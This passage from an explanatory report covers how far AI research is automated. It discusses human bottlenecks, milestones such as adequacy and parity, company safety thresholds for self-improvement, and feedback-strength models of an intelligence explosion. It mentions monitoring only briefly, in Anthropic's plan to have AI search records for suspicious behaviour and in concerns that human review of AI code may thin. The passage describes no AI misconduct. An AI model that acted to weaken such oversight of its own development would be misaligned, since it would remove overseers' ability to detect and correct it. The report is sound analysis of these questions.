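A person is in the loop if the work can't go ahead without them, and they limit the loop if their working faster would speed up the work. Someone can be in the loop and barely limit it, though people often assume that being in the loop means limiting it. For example, if a manager takes an hour to approve a six-week training run, removing the manager would save only 0.1% of the time. Removing people also doesn't remove every limit. In the worked example, a project without any human judgment could be only four times as fast as the original, because it would still have to wait for chips.

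People can even stay in the loop permanently while progress accelerates. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, models AI research as a set of complementary tasks, some of which only people can do. That share shrinks as AI improves but never reaches zero. With AI labour unlimited on all the other tasks, the most research a staff of size *L* could produce is

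ceiling = L × (human-only share)^(−1/(1 − σ))

Tadepalli sets σ at 0.61. At that value, each halving of the share of tasks that only humans can do raises the ceiling almost sixfold, because the same people concentrate on half as many tasks and those tasks make up less of the whole. If the share shrinks fast enough, the remaining human work never stops the acceleration.

A company also needs enough AI labour to approach the ceiling. If agents take over more tasks but run on the same chips, those chips have to cover more work. Progress is therefore limited by the slower of two rates: how quickly AI learns new tasks and how quickly each chip's output on automated tasks rises. Output per chip was the tighter limit in 80% of Tadepalli's simulations. The model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so it can't show whether a shortage of that compute would stop the acceleration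 first.

A company can find its limit by looking at what is waiting. If finished code sits in a queue for reviewers, people are the limit. If reviewers are idle until an experiment finishes, compute is the limit. A short queue can mislead, though, because reviewers can also keep up by reading less carefully. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a software company that set out to double its output and succeeded. The load on each reviewer roughly doubled and AI came to do more of the reviewing than people did, while the rates at which changes were accepted and later undone stayed about the same. But the rate of undone changes counts only the mistakes that somebody noticed, so it can't show whether people were still checking the code as closely.

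## Milestones between assistant and autonomous developer

People can stay involved in AI development while limiting it less and less, so their presence is a poor guide to how far automation has gone. Several forecasters and AI companies instead measure automation by what AI could replace, and have set milestones between a coding assistant and a system that builds its successor alone. In *Six Milestones for AI Automation* (2026), on the blog Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra points out that exact definitions matter more as a milestone gets closer. For someone who expects powerful AI within a few years, changing the definition can double or triple the predicted time until the milestone.

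### Removing the people or the machines

Cotra asks how much output an industry would lose if nobody could work in it. At any point so far, farming would have lost all its output, because tractors and combine harvesters need people to operate them. An industry reaches *adequacy* when machines alone can produce anything, however slowly. It reaches *parity* when losing the machines would slow it down more than losing the people. It reaches *supremacy* when output would rise if the people left. Chess has already reached supremacy, because a computer playing alone wins more games per dollar than a computer with a human partner, who adds costs but no strength.

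The two losses don't have to add up to 100%. Removing the machines from farming would probably cut the harvest by well over 90%, and removing the farmers would cut it by 100%.

The invented ten-week research project illustrates the milestones with numbers. With agents that make execution 20 times faster, people and agents together finish it in 4.3 weeks. Without the agents it would take ten weeks again, so the company would work at 43% of its current pace. Suppose instead that the company removes the people, and that the agents also make decisions 20 times faster than people do. The agents would then finish a project in about 2.9 weeks. But suppose they also choose projects badly, and need several to produce as much value as one project chosen by people.

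| Projects the agents need per valuable result | Weeks per result | Pace without people (people and agents together = 100%) | Milestone reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| They never get one | – | 0% | None |
| 10 | 29 | 15% | Adequacy |
| 3 | 8.6 | 50% | Parity |
| 1.8 | 5.2 | 83% | Parity |
| 1.25 | 3.6 | 120% | Supremacy |

In the last row, the agents still choose projects less well than people do, and waste one in five. But the company would be faster without people, because it loses more time waiting for human decisions than it does on wasted projects.

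Earlier in 2026, Cotra defined full automation of AI research and development differently. It is reached when the leading company could fire all its technical staff and progress on relevant benchmarks would slow by less than 25%, a figure Cotra calls arbitrary. The agents in the fourth row pass this test. A company could therefore have "fully automated" its research and still have good reason to keep its researchers.

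In April 2026 Cotra thought that AI research had probably not reached adequacy, because if agents took over everything, they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. Cotra wasn't sure, and expected adequacy within a couple of years, parity about two years later and supremacy within another year. The last step is short in this forecast because parity would in effect give AI research millions of researchers instead of thousands.

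AI research may reach adequacy without anyone noticing, because no company would hand its research to agents that can barely do it. Projects like A-Evolve-Training are the closest thing to a trial so far, but A-Evolve-Training covered only the later stages of training, and people set its objective.

### Job descriptions for an AI researcher

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, defines its milestones by the jobs an AI system could do (quoted in Cunningham). A *superhuman coder* can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading AI company does, much faster and more cheaply. A *superhuman AI researcher* can do the whole job of the best human researcher, faster and cheaply enough for the company to run many copies. An update in December 2025 set the thresholds at 30 times the speed and 30 times as many agents, and required the system to be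 able to do the same for top researchers' jobs in other specialities. The next two milestones are a *superintelligent AI researcher*, which is vastly better than the best human researchers, and artificial superintelligence, which is much better than the best person at every cognitive task.

The researcher milestone differs from the coder milestone mainly in requiring judgment rather than just execution. The definitions include speed and price, so a high score on a test of ability isn't enough to show that an AI has reached a milestone. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* adds a similar condition to METR's time horizon, counting a task only if the AI completes it at least as quickly and cheaply as a person would.

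Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, use the term "AI systems for AI R&D automation", or ASARA, for systems that could substitute for any remote research worker at a leading AI company. "Remote" limits the definition to work people can do through a computer, which excludes installing chips, for example. Later that year, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden gave ASARA a more demanding definition, under which each human researcher would have to be replaced by 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast.

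The later definition is much harder to meet than the earlier one. It requires a company with 1,000 researchers to get as much thinking done as 900,000 people. If the company's AI matched its researchers but it had only enough chips to run 1,000 copies at human speed, it would meet the earlier definition and miss the later one by a factor of 900. With experiment compute unchanged, 900 times the labour would speed up research at most 42-fold in the formula that Redwood Research uses, and only about 5.5-fold if the exponent on labour is 0.25, as Anthropic's figures imply.

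OpenAI also describes its two goals as jobs. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'*, chief executive Sam Altman said in October 2025 that the company could plausibly have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028. OpenAI later said it had reached the intern goal on schedule. That milestone is one of the least demanding because the system only has to carry out well-defined tasks under human direction. OpenAI set no success rate or price, and a system that needs frequent correction can still qualify because the definition includes human direction.

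The definition of the automated researcher is looser. OpenAI describes a system that can work "under human supervision" to advance deep learning and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend). *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes one that sets its own research questions and needs less human input. *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher* (Heaven, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, imagines "a whole research lab in a data center".

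Supervision could mean approving every experiment or reading a report once a month, so people may well disagree in March 2028 about whether OpenAI has reached its goal. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* (September 2026) also lists finding ways for people "to remain part of the self-improvement loop" as an aim. A system that met the goal with people still involved might never build a successor alone, which Favaro and Clark's definition of recursive self-improvement requires.

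### Thresholds in company safety rules

AI companies have put similar milestones into their safety policies and committed to some action when AI reaches one. Some milestones are based on a particular ability, some on whether AI could replace certain staff, and others on how fast AI is progressing.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two thresholds for self-improvement. A model reaches "High" if it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how those researchers worked in 2024. OpenAI must then tighten its security. A model reaches "Critical" if it can improve itself recursively, which the framework equates with fully automated AI research and development. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

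A model is rated Critical if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it brings about a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equal progress took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. At that speed, a step like the one from OpenAI's o1 model to o3 would take four weeks.

The two signs can come apart. A company whose staff still chose every experiment might reach five times its 2024 pace, and it would then count as having fully automated its research when it hadn't. The ability is also vague. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* objects that models are already superhuman at some narrow tasks, and that the framework has no criterion for what more a "superhuman research-scientist" must do. The same critique notes that self-improvement was the only tracked risk in the system card for GPT-5.5 that no outside organisation had evaluated.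 (A system card is the report that a developer publishes with a new model.)

OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it would revise the framework. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the need for safeguards throughout training as well as at release. The existing thresholds still applied in September, when the company gave its first Critical rating, to Astra. *Path to Astra* explains that the rating was for cybersecurity, not self-improvement. OpenAI had already moved work on Astra to more secure environments and put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold, but it was releasing the model within days of the rating. A Critical rating can therefore lead to a delay and stronger safeguards without stopping development for long.

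*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes the two ways to reach the threshold in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.4 of which has been in force since July 2026. The first is a model that could do the work of the company's entire research and engineering staff at a competitive price. The second is a doubling of the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings as much as two would at the baseline. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration. Such a doubling can meet the threshold whether Anthropic observes it or expects it.

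An earlier version of the threshold referred to compressing two years of progress into one, which some readers took to mean doubling researchers' productivity. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) clarified that it meant progress in AI capabilities as a whole. If it had meant researchers' productivity, the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported that month with Claude Mythos Preview would already have met the threshold.

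The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has separate thresholds for accelerating AI research and automating it. A model meets the first if its use has made AI progress substantially faster than in the past. It meets the second if it could fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at roughly the same total cost. "Substantially" is less precise than Anthropic's doubling or OpenAI's factor of five.

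### Anthropic's determinations in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold then in force, but added that ruling this out with confidence was getting harder and took more subjective judgment than it would like. METR, in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), did not think the company had adequately supported its conclusion that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

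In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR saw the unredacted version and calculated from its figures that the factor was 1.97, as Zinner reports. One year had therefore brought as much progress as 1.97 years would have at the baseline rate. That is about 1.5% short of the threshold, but nobody can measure AI progress that precisely. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low but thought it plausible that those models had crossed the threshold. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

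The factor alone couldn't have settled the question, because the cause of the speed-up also matters under the policy. Anthropic was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the acceleration in 2025, though it believed its models had since been key to sustaining the faster pace.

On November 9, 2026, Anthropic reported in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 that the model had not met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and did not seem close to replacing the company's research staff. The next day, in an amendment to its share-offering prospectus, Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold, because of its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. Zinner notes that both statements can be true, since the system card concerns one model and the prospectus concerns the company's direction.

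But outsiders can't check this expectation. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from discussing forecasts for future models, and the prospectus doesn't specify which models the company means, how much acceleration it expects or when. Under the policy, Anthropic plans to record all critical AI development work and have AI search the records for suspicious behaviour by people and AI systems.

### One company on every scale

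Imagine a company with 1,000 researchers. Its AI agents write code better, faster and more cheaply than its best engineers, and complete research tasks that would take a person a week, but they choose projects badly. The company's progress would slow by half without the agents and by 90% without the people. Over the past year its models improved twice as fast as in 2024, mainly because of the agents, and its managers expect the pace to keep rising.

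| Milestone | What it tests | Has the company reached it? |
|---|---|---|
| Adequacy (Cotra) | Output without people | Yes; a tenth of the pace remains |
| Parity (Cotra) | Whether losing AI costs more than losing people | No; 50% against 90% |
| Superhuman coder (AI Futures Project) | Ability, with conditions on speed and price | Yes |
| Superhuman AI researcher (AI Futures Project) | A replaced job, with the same conditions | No |
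| ASARA (Eth and Davidson) | Replaced jobs | No |
| Research intern (OpenAI) | Ability, under human direction | Yes |
| Automated researcher (OpenAI) | Ability, under human supervision | Probably not |
| High (OpenAI) | Help to staff, compared with a human assistant | Almost certainly |
| Critical (OpenAI) | Ability, or measured speed | No; twice the 2024 pace, not five times |
| Staff replacement (Anthropic) | Replaced jobs, at competitive cost | No |
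| Doubled pace (Anthropic) | Observed or expected speed | Yes |
| Acceleration (Google DeepMind) | Measured speed | Probably |
| Automation (Google DeepMind) | A replaced team, at comparable cost | No |

Under Anthropic's policy, this company has crossed the threshold. Under OpenAI's framework, it can continue development with tighter security, and would have to halt only if its pace rose by a further factor of two and a half. On Cotra's scale, it has passed the first of three milestones. It would be accurate to say either that the company has reached a major threshold for automated AI research or that it is nowhere near automating its researchers.

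The same change could also move the company up one scale but not another. If the company bought many more chips, its models might improve five times as fast as in 2024 even though its agents were no better at research. OpenAI's framework requires the model to be "causing" the faster progress, which suggests that progress from extra chips shouldn't count, but it gives no method for separating the model's contribution from that of the chips. If the agents instead became much better at choosing projects but people still made the choices, the company could reach parity without any change in its pace.

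### Ranked levels don't show distances

Each scale ranks its levels without showing how far apart they are. A company that has passed two of Cotra's three milestones is not necessarily two thirds of the way to the last one. In the worked example, parity requires about two in seven of the agents' projects to succeed, and supremacy requires two in three. The time between them depends on how hard it is to improve the agents' choices, which the milestones don't measure.

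The distance to a milestone can change even if the AI stays the same. Suppose the agents need five projects for each valuable result. Working alone, they take about 14 weeks per result, while people without agents take ten, so the company is below parity. Then it buys enough chips to halve the wait for experiments. The agents now take about 8.1 weeks and the people 8.75, so the company has reached parity without improving its AI. The extra chips help the agents more because the agents spend nearly all their time waiting for experiments.

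The AI Futures Project defines the gap between a superhuman and a superintelligent AI researcher as twice the gap between an automated version of a typical AI company researcher and the superhuman one. If the typical researcher is at 0 on a scale of skill and the superhuman one is at 1, the superintelligent one is at 3. These gaps are in skill, so AI might cross the second in less time than the first if research had sped up enough by then.

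Safety planning depends on the time between levels. OpenAI's framework requires the company to have made significant progress by High on the safety and security work it will need at Critical. This works well if the two levels are years apart, but if they are three months apart, a company that starts preparing in earnest at High will probably be too late. The definitions of the two levels don't indicate how much time will separate them.

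### What AI could do and what it does

Most of these milestones concern what AI *could* replace, but a company may not use everything its models can do. When a model finishes training, it has not yet replaced anyone. Safety rules may keep a capable model out of some research, as happened with Astra in August 2026. Use also depends on researchers' habits. OpenAI's heaviest users of agents spend more than ten times as much on them as its median researcher.

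A company can also automate work before AI does it well. If it replaced half its researchers with agents to save money, and the agents did worse research, progress would slow. A count of replaced staff would show more automation, but the company would be no closer to a self-improving system.

A model's unused abilities still matter for safety, because a company can drop its own restrictions in a day, and a thief who copied the model wouldn't be bound by them. Actual use matters more for forecasting the pace of progress. A policy that has to serve both purposes needs tests of both ability and use, which is a good reason for OpenAI and Anthropic to combine them.

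Some tests also give warning earlier than others. Measurements of speed give late warning, because the research behind a new model is over before its benchmark scores can show any acceleration. Anthropic acknowledged in its prospectus that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it had happened. Tests of ability should give earlier warning, but according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, Anthropic's best task-based tests have saturated, meaning its models score so close to the maximum that the results reveal little about further progress.

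## Feedback strength as a number

Milestones don't measure how an improvement in AI affects the pace of the next one, so a company can pass several without its progress speeding up. Cunningham and colleagues build a model that expresses this effect as a single number, the feedback strength. If it is above one, progress speeds up even if the company hires nobody and buys no chips. Their figures imply a value just under 0.6, but plausible changes to the inputs can lower it to 0.1 or raise it above one.

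### From one improvement to the next

The model works with elasticities. The elasticity of an output with respect to an input is the percentage change in the output that a 1% change in the input causes, while all other inputs stay the same:

elasticity of Y with respect to X = (% change in Y) / (% change in X)

If 1% more researchers make 0.5% more discoveries, the elasticity is 0.5. Elasticities suit feedback loops because they multiply along a chain. If X raises Y with an elasticity of 2, and Y raises Z with an elasticity of 0.3, then a 1% rise in X raises Z by 0.6%.

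The starting point is a theory of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI, the theory is that the rate at which researchers improve algorithmic efficiency depends on the number of researchers and on how efficient the algorithms already are. Past discoveries can speed up progress by providing better tools, or slow it down by leaving only the harder ideas. In most industries the second effect is stronger, so a staff of fixed size achieves smaller and smaller percentage gains.

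Cunningham and colleagues then add AI, which creates a second path from past discoveries to new ones:

algorithmic efficiency → capability → research effort → new algorithmic improvements → algorithmic efficiency

More efficient algorithms produce a more capable model from the same training compute. That model does more of the research, which makes the algorithms even more efficient. "Research effort" is a single quantity that combines staff, AI agents and the compute for experiments.

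Suppose that efficiency has just risen by 1%. The remaining ideas are now slightly harder to find, so the company needs more research effort to keep improving at the same percentage rate. How much more depends on the return to research, which is how fast efficiency grows relative to research effort when progress is steady. With a return of 1, effort has to rise by 1%. With a return of 0.5, it has to rise by 2%. But the gain in efficiency has also made the company's models more capable, and this adds research effort. If it adds more than the company needs, the next 1% arrives sooner than the last. That happens when

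return to research × response of research effort to capability × response of capability to efficiency > 1

The product on the left is the feedback strength, and its value determines which of three regimes a company is in. The table shows how long each doubling of efficiency takes if the first takes a year, staff and chips stay fixed, the return to research is 1, and twice the effort produces improvements twice as fast.

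| Feedback strength | First doubling (months) | Second | Third | Fourth | Regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 | 17 | 24 | 34 | Fading |
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 | 12 | Steady |
| 1.5 | 12 | 8.5 | 6 | 4.2 | Accelerating |

Fading progress continues, but its percentage rate keeps falling. Steady progress requires a feedback strength of exactly one, so a real company with fixed inputs will almost always be above or below that.

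### Filling in the numbers

To estimate the return to research, Cunningham and colleagues divide the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. They use a 2024 estimate that efficiency tripled every year. Staff numbers and the stock of chips also roughly tripled each year, so the return is ln 3 / ln 3, or 1.

It is harder to observe how much capability improves with algorithmic efficiency, so they assume that doubling efficiency helps a model as much as doubling its training compute. In Epoch AI's data, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rise by about 6.5 points for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute, so doubling compute adds about 4.5 points and multiplying it by ten adds about 15.

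With these two values, the condition holds if each additional ECI point raises research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%, which is roughly how much algorithms must improve to gain a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 had made its research at least 15% more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues have almost no direct evidence on how much a point is really worth, so they make a rough comparison. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 together with the first version of Claude Code. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineers at all. By April 2026, Anthropic's technical staff were reporting a fourfold gain in productivity. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, so

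feedback strength = 1 × (ln 4 / 16) × 6.5 ≈ 0.56

When algorithms become twice as efficient, research effort would have to double to keep the pace of progress from falling, but by this estimate effort rises by only about 48%.

### What could move the result

In their METR note, Whitfill and Cunningham describe the calibration as "very loose" and a first draft. The table shows how changing one part of the calculation affects the feedback strength. The last two rows use invented numbers.

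| Assumption | Feedback strength |
|---|---|
| Original calculation | 0.56 |
| Staff are four times as productive, but labour is only part of research | 0.31 |
| Staff are 1.55 times as productive, and labour is only part of research | 0.10 |
| Algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, not three | 1.18 |
| Agents take 10% of research spending, and their use grows 100-fold every six months | 0.32 |
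| Most of the productivity gain came with the last five ECI points | 1.28 |

The fourfold gain is very likely too high, as Cunningham and colleagues say. It comes from a survey about Claude Mythos Preview, while the 16 points end at a different model. It also describes people's work rather than research as a whole. Redwood Research's formula converts the fourfold gain into research that is 2.15 times as fast, which lowers the feedback strength to 0.31. Redwood's own guess, that staff sped up by a factor of 1.55, lowers it to 0.10.

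But an average over 16 points can hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised research productivity far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. If staff became 1.5 times as productive over the first 11 points and the rest of the fourfold gain came over the last five, each of those five points would have raised productivity by about 22%, well above the threshold. Nobody has published figures that would confirm or exclude this.

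The estimate of the return to research could be too low or too high. Cunningham and colleagues also list a newer estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting every stage of training. If research effort still only triples, the return is 2.1 and the feedback strength rises above one. But research effort may now be growing faster too, because OpenAI gave its internal agents 100 times as much compute within six months. If agents accounted for a tenth of OpenAI's research spending and kept growing at that rate, research effort would rise almost sevenfold a year and the return would fall to under 0.6.

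The value of 6.5 depends on better algorithms and more compute being interchangeable. Experiments by Gundlach and colleagues suggest that they aren't, because the largest gains appeared only in large training runs. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which better algorithms help only while there is enough compute to use them, so a company with a fixed stock of chips eventually stops improving. But they add that developers may have found methods that suit large runs because they expected to afford ever larger ones, and that a company that couldn't buy more chips might look for different methods.

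Another way to estimate what an ECI point is worth is to use spending instead of surveys. A company that spends its research budget sensibly funds each input in proportion to what it contributes, so the share spent on running agents indicates how much agents contribute. Older data suggest that raising a model's score by one point is worth as much as running 15 to 30% more copies of it. Even at 30%, agents would have to take up just over half of the research budget for a point to add 15% to research effort. At 15%, a point would add slightly less than that even if the whole budget went to agents. No company publishes this share, although it would be one of the more useful figures to have.

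Whitfill and Cunningham think the most uncertain relationship in the model is the effect of better AI models on the rate of algorithmic progress. They don't rule out a rapid acceleration that lasts for some time.

### How much of the gain reaches the next model

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, derives a similar threshold, with a term for the work that gets lost on the way to the next model. The result is a reproduction number, which works like the one for an infectious disease. Above one, each round of improvement causes a larger one, and below one the effect dies away:

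reproduction number = χ × a / σ

The gain *a* measures how much a step in AI's research ability would raise research productivity if nothing useful were lost. The share χ, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of that gain that remains after review, testing, training and deployment. The hardening σ measures how quickly further improvements become more difficult, and is unrelated to the σ that economists use for substitution.

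People can be part of every step without making χ small. In this example with invented numbers, two companies work on equally hard problems.

| Company | Gain (a) | Share that survives (χ) | Hardening (σ) | Reproduction number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People choose and check the agents' work | 3 | 0.8 | 2 | 1.2 |
| Agents work alone | 4 | 0.4 | 2 | 0.8 |

The agents that work alone produce more work, but much of it fails evaluation, can't run safely or never gets into the next model. The supervised company has the stronger loop because its staff choose well and approve good work quickly. This advantage can disappear as output grows. If reviewers fall behind and only half of the gain survives, the supervised company's feedback strength drops to 0.75. Burtsev therefore allows χ to depend on how much work passes through the pipeline.

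The same distinction weakens the estimate of 0.56. Anthropic's staff reported how much more they got done, which is closer to *a* than to χ × *a*. If 60% of the gain survived, the feedback strength would be about 0.34. Burtsev's own model can't be used to get a better estimate, because nobody has directly measured the gain, the surviving share or the hardening.

### Fast progress proves little

Hiring people and buying chips speed up progress in Burtsev's model but leave the reproduction number unchanged, because discoveries come faster and the easy ideas run out faster by the same proportion. A company that doubles its stock of chips every few months could therefore improve very quickly with a reproduction number of 0.7, while a poorer one improves slowly with a number of 1.1. Burtsev concludes that fast progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of self-amplification. Recognising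 self-amplification would require measuring the gain and the hardening over several development cycles.

Delay makes amplification harder to see. An improvement pays off only once a successor model that contains it is doing research, and in that time its effect can grow by at most a factor equal to the reproduction number. The fastest possible growth rate is therefore

fastest growth rate = ln(reproduction number) / delay

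With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a delay of six months, an initial advantage takes at least 1.9 years to double. If the company shortens the delay to three months, the minimum falls to about 11 months. More chips and staff can bring the doubling time closer to this minimum but can't lower the minimum. Just after the reproduction number passes one, growth is even slower and looks like ordinary progress.

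Delay also affects how far an acceleration can go. In many economic models, including the basic one by Cunningham and colleagues, improvements feed back instantly, so growth above the threshold can become infinite by a particular date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, shows that this result depends on ignoring the time each round of improvement takes. If every round takes at least a week, only a limited number fit into a year. Each round adds a finite amount, so the total stays finite however quickly the gains grow.

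Growth can become infinite by a fixed date only if the rounds shorten fast enough that their total length is finite, as the fixed team's doublings did in the earlier example. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on don't shorten fast enough, because their sum grows without limit. Ord thinks it highly unlikely that real rounds can become arbitrarily short, because each involves work such as training a model or making chips. Progress can still be faster than exponential, which Ord regards as the normal outcome of a strong loop, with infinite growth as a special case.

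An acceleration can also end because the current approach nears its limit. In one version of Burtsev's model, hardening is 2 at the start, 4 when AI is halfway to that limit, and 10 when it is four fifths of the way there. A loop with a feedback strength of 1.5 at the start falls to 0.75 by the halfway point if nothing else changes. A new type of network could raise the limit and start another acceleration.

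Even a short period with a reproduction number above one can matter. In a simulation that Burtsev calls weakly supercritical, the number peaks at about 1.06 and drops back below one before AI reaches the halfway point. AI still gets there after about 13 years, compared with 24 in a run without feedback. Burtsev chose these settings to show how the model behaves, so the times aren't forecasts.

### Several companies can pass one together

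AI companies learn from one another's papers, hire one another's staff and use some of the same tools, so an improvement at one company can speed up research at another. Suppose a 1% improvement at either of two companies leads to a further 0.7% there and 0.4% at the other. Without the transfers between them, each company would have a reproduction number of 0.7 and its gains would die away. With the transfers, a 1% improvement leads to further gains totalling 1.1% across both companies, then 1.21%, and the gains keep growing. For more than two companies, or unequal ones, Burtsev puts all the transfers in a matrix and uses its largest eigenvalue, which corresponds to the 1.1 in this example.

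Burtsev's simulations compare three companies that share a lot with three that share little. Every company in the open group starts with a feedback strength below one, while the leader of the closed group starts at exactly one. The open group also has 20% less research effort, yet it moves from human-level AI to far more capable AI in 2.8 years, compared with 6.1 for the closed group. These settings are invented too, but the argument behind them is sound. A company that correctly reports a feedback strength below one has not shown that the industry's is below one, and a rule that limits each company separately could miss an acceleration across all of them.

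### Loops through revenue, chips and running costs

The analysis so far has held the stock of chips fixed, so it leaves out the loop in which revenue from better models buys more chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models this economic loop together with a technological one, in which research in one field makes research in other fields more productive. For example, better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips help software research. In this model, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns, even if neither is strong enough alone.

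Cunningham and colleagues include a similar condition in their model, in which the strengths of the loops add up. Suppose each ECI point increases what a company can spend on chips by 7%, a figure invented for this example. More training compute raises capability with the same elasticity of 6.5, so the loop through training compute has a strength of 0.07 × 6.5, or about 0.46. Adding the 0.56 from algorithms brings the total to about 1.02, before counting any additional chips for experiments and agents.

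It is hard to estimate how strongly budgets respond to capability, because AI companies fund most of their spending with investors' money rather than revenue, and investors may pay today for capabilities they expect in three years. The economic loop is also slower than the one through algorithms, because data centres take time to build.

Davidson and colleagues also run a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress. In it, growth becomes infinite within six years if AI takes over all software research and 5% of the work in other sectors. The estimate of 0.56 is consistent with this result because it describes a company where people still do much of the research. Bottlenecks don't change the result as long as AI takes over further tasks fast enough. But if Ord is right about the length of each round, the six years are better read as the time until growth becomes too fast for the model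 to describe.

Another feedback loop works through the cost of running models. Capable models can find ways to make agents cheaper to run, so the same chips can run more of them. This could push a company past the threshold even if the main loop is too weak to do so alone. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR experiment which suggests that this loop is currently weak as well. Agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. They found the first improvements cheaply but made little progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human contributors spent about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed, and their returns fell much more slowly. Making agents cheaper to run doesn't help much if the extra agents soon stop finding improvements.

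### Narrow acceleration and growth spurts

In the basic model, the same capability improves algorithms and does useful work in the rest of the economy. Cunningham and colleagues also consider a version that separates narrow capability, which AI needs to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which makes it valuable elsewhere. Only narrow capability feeds back into research, so AI research could accelerate with little effect on the rest of the economy.

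Suppose that algorithmic efficiency doubles after 12 months, then after another 8.5 and another 6, as in the accelerating case above. If the first doubling adds four points of broad capability, the second adds two and the third adds one, broad capability grows by 0.33 points a month at first, then 0.24, then 0.17. Broad progress slows down even though research is speeding up.

This could happen if algorithms soon become good enough for work that is easy to check, while a lack of data holds back other work. The narrow acceleration would probably include much of mathematics and programming, as well as AI research, so its effects could still be large. The separation is also unlikely to be permanent, because an AI system that is only good at optimisation might discover a way for models to learn from far less data, which would quickly help with everything else. Cunningham and colleagues still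 think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one.

Acceleration may also come in spurts, because AI is better at improving some parts of training than others. In the earlier example, training had two equally costly processes, and AI made one ten times as efficient but couldn't improve the other. The improved process then accounts for only 9% of the remaining cost instead of 50%. Making it another 1% more efficient reduces the total cost by about 0.09%, compared with 0.5% before. The feedback through that process weakens in proportion, so a strength of 1.5 would fall to less than 0.3. Progress then slows again unless AI learns to improve the other process too.

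During a spurt, the measured feedback strength could be well above one. To judge how long the spurt will last, a company would also need to know which parts of training are improving and how much of the total cost they still make up.

### Can one number stand for capability?

All of these calculations treat capability as one quantity. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI, acknowledges that capabilities "cannot be fully described by a single number". It cites an analysis that found a second pattern in the same data, strong coding with weak vision and mathematics. The analyst nicknamed this pattern, which is common in Claude models, "Claudiness". *Frontier Lag* (2026) objects that any single index reduces a profile of many abilities to one number. *AI Cartography* (2026) proves that two models can have the same total score but different strengths whenever a benchmark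 depends on more than one ability.

The objection matters here because some abilities help AI research much more than others. A model that gains an ECI point by getting better at finding bugs in training code should speed up research more than one that gains a point by reading charts better. A point may therefore not add a fixed amount of research effort. The 16 points in the calibration came from Claude models, which are unusually good at coding, while the slope of 6.5 comes from many companies' models. Multiplying the 16 points by that slope treats points gained by Claude models as equivalent to points gained by the wider group.

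There is still a good case for using a single scale. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) finds that one underlying factor accounts for 79.4% of the variation in frontier models' benchmark scores, so models that do well on one test mostly do well on the others. The choice of units also makes no difference, because if ECI points were half as large, a doubling of compute would add twice as many, each would add half as much research effort, and the product would stay the same.

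The condition depends on how much research effort rises when algorithms become more efficient, and capability is only the step between them. A company that could measure this response directly could leave out the index and wouldn't need to define capability. It would still have to define research effort, which raises a similar problem of adding unlike things together.

Ord's version of the objection is that many modellers measure how efficiently AI runs and then draw conclusions about intelligence. In their models, doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers without making them cleverer. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" rather than an intelligence explosion. These models may give a useful lower bound, because a company could also make its researchers cleverer, but they leave out the process that Good originally described.

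Tadepalli makes a similar point about the standard economic model, in which enough weak researchers can replace any strong one. This implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, so he separates the share of tasks that AI can do (capability) from its output per chip (efficiency). Each has its own return, and both returns must exceed one.
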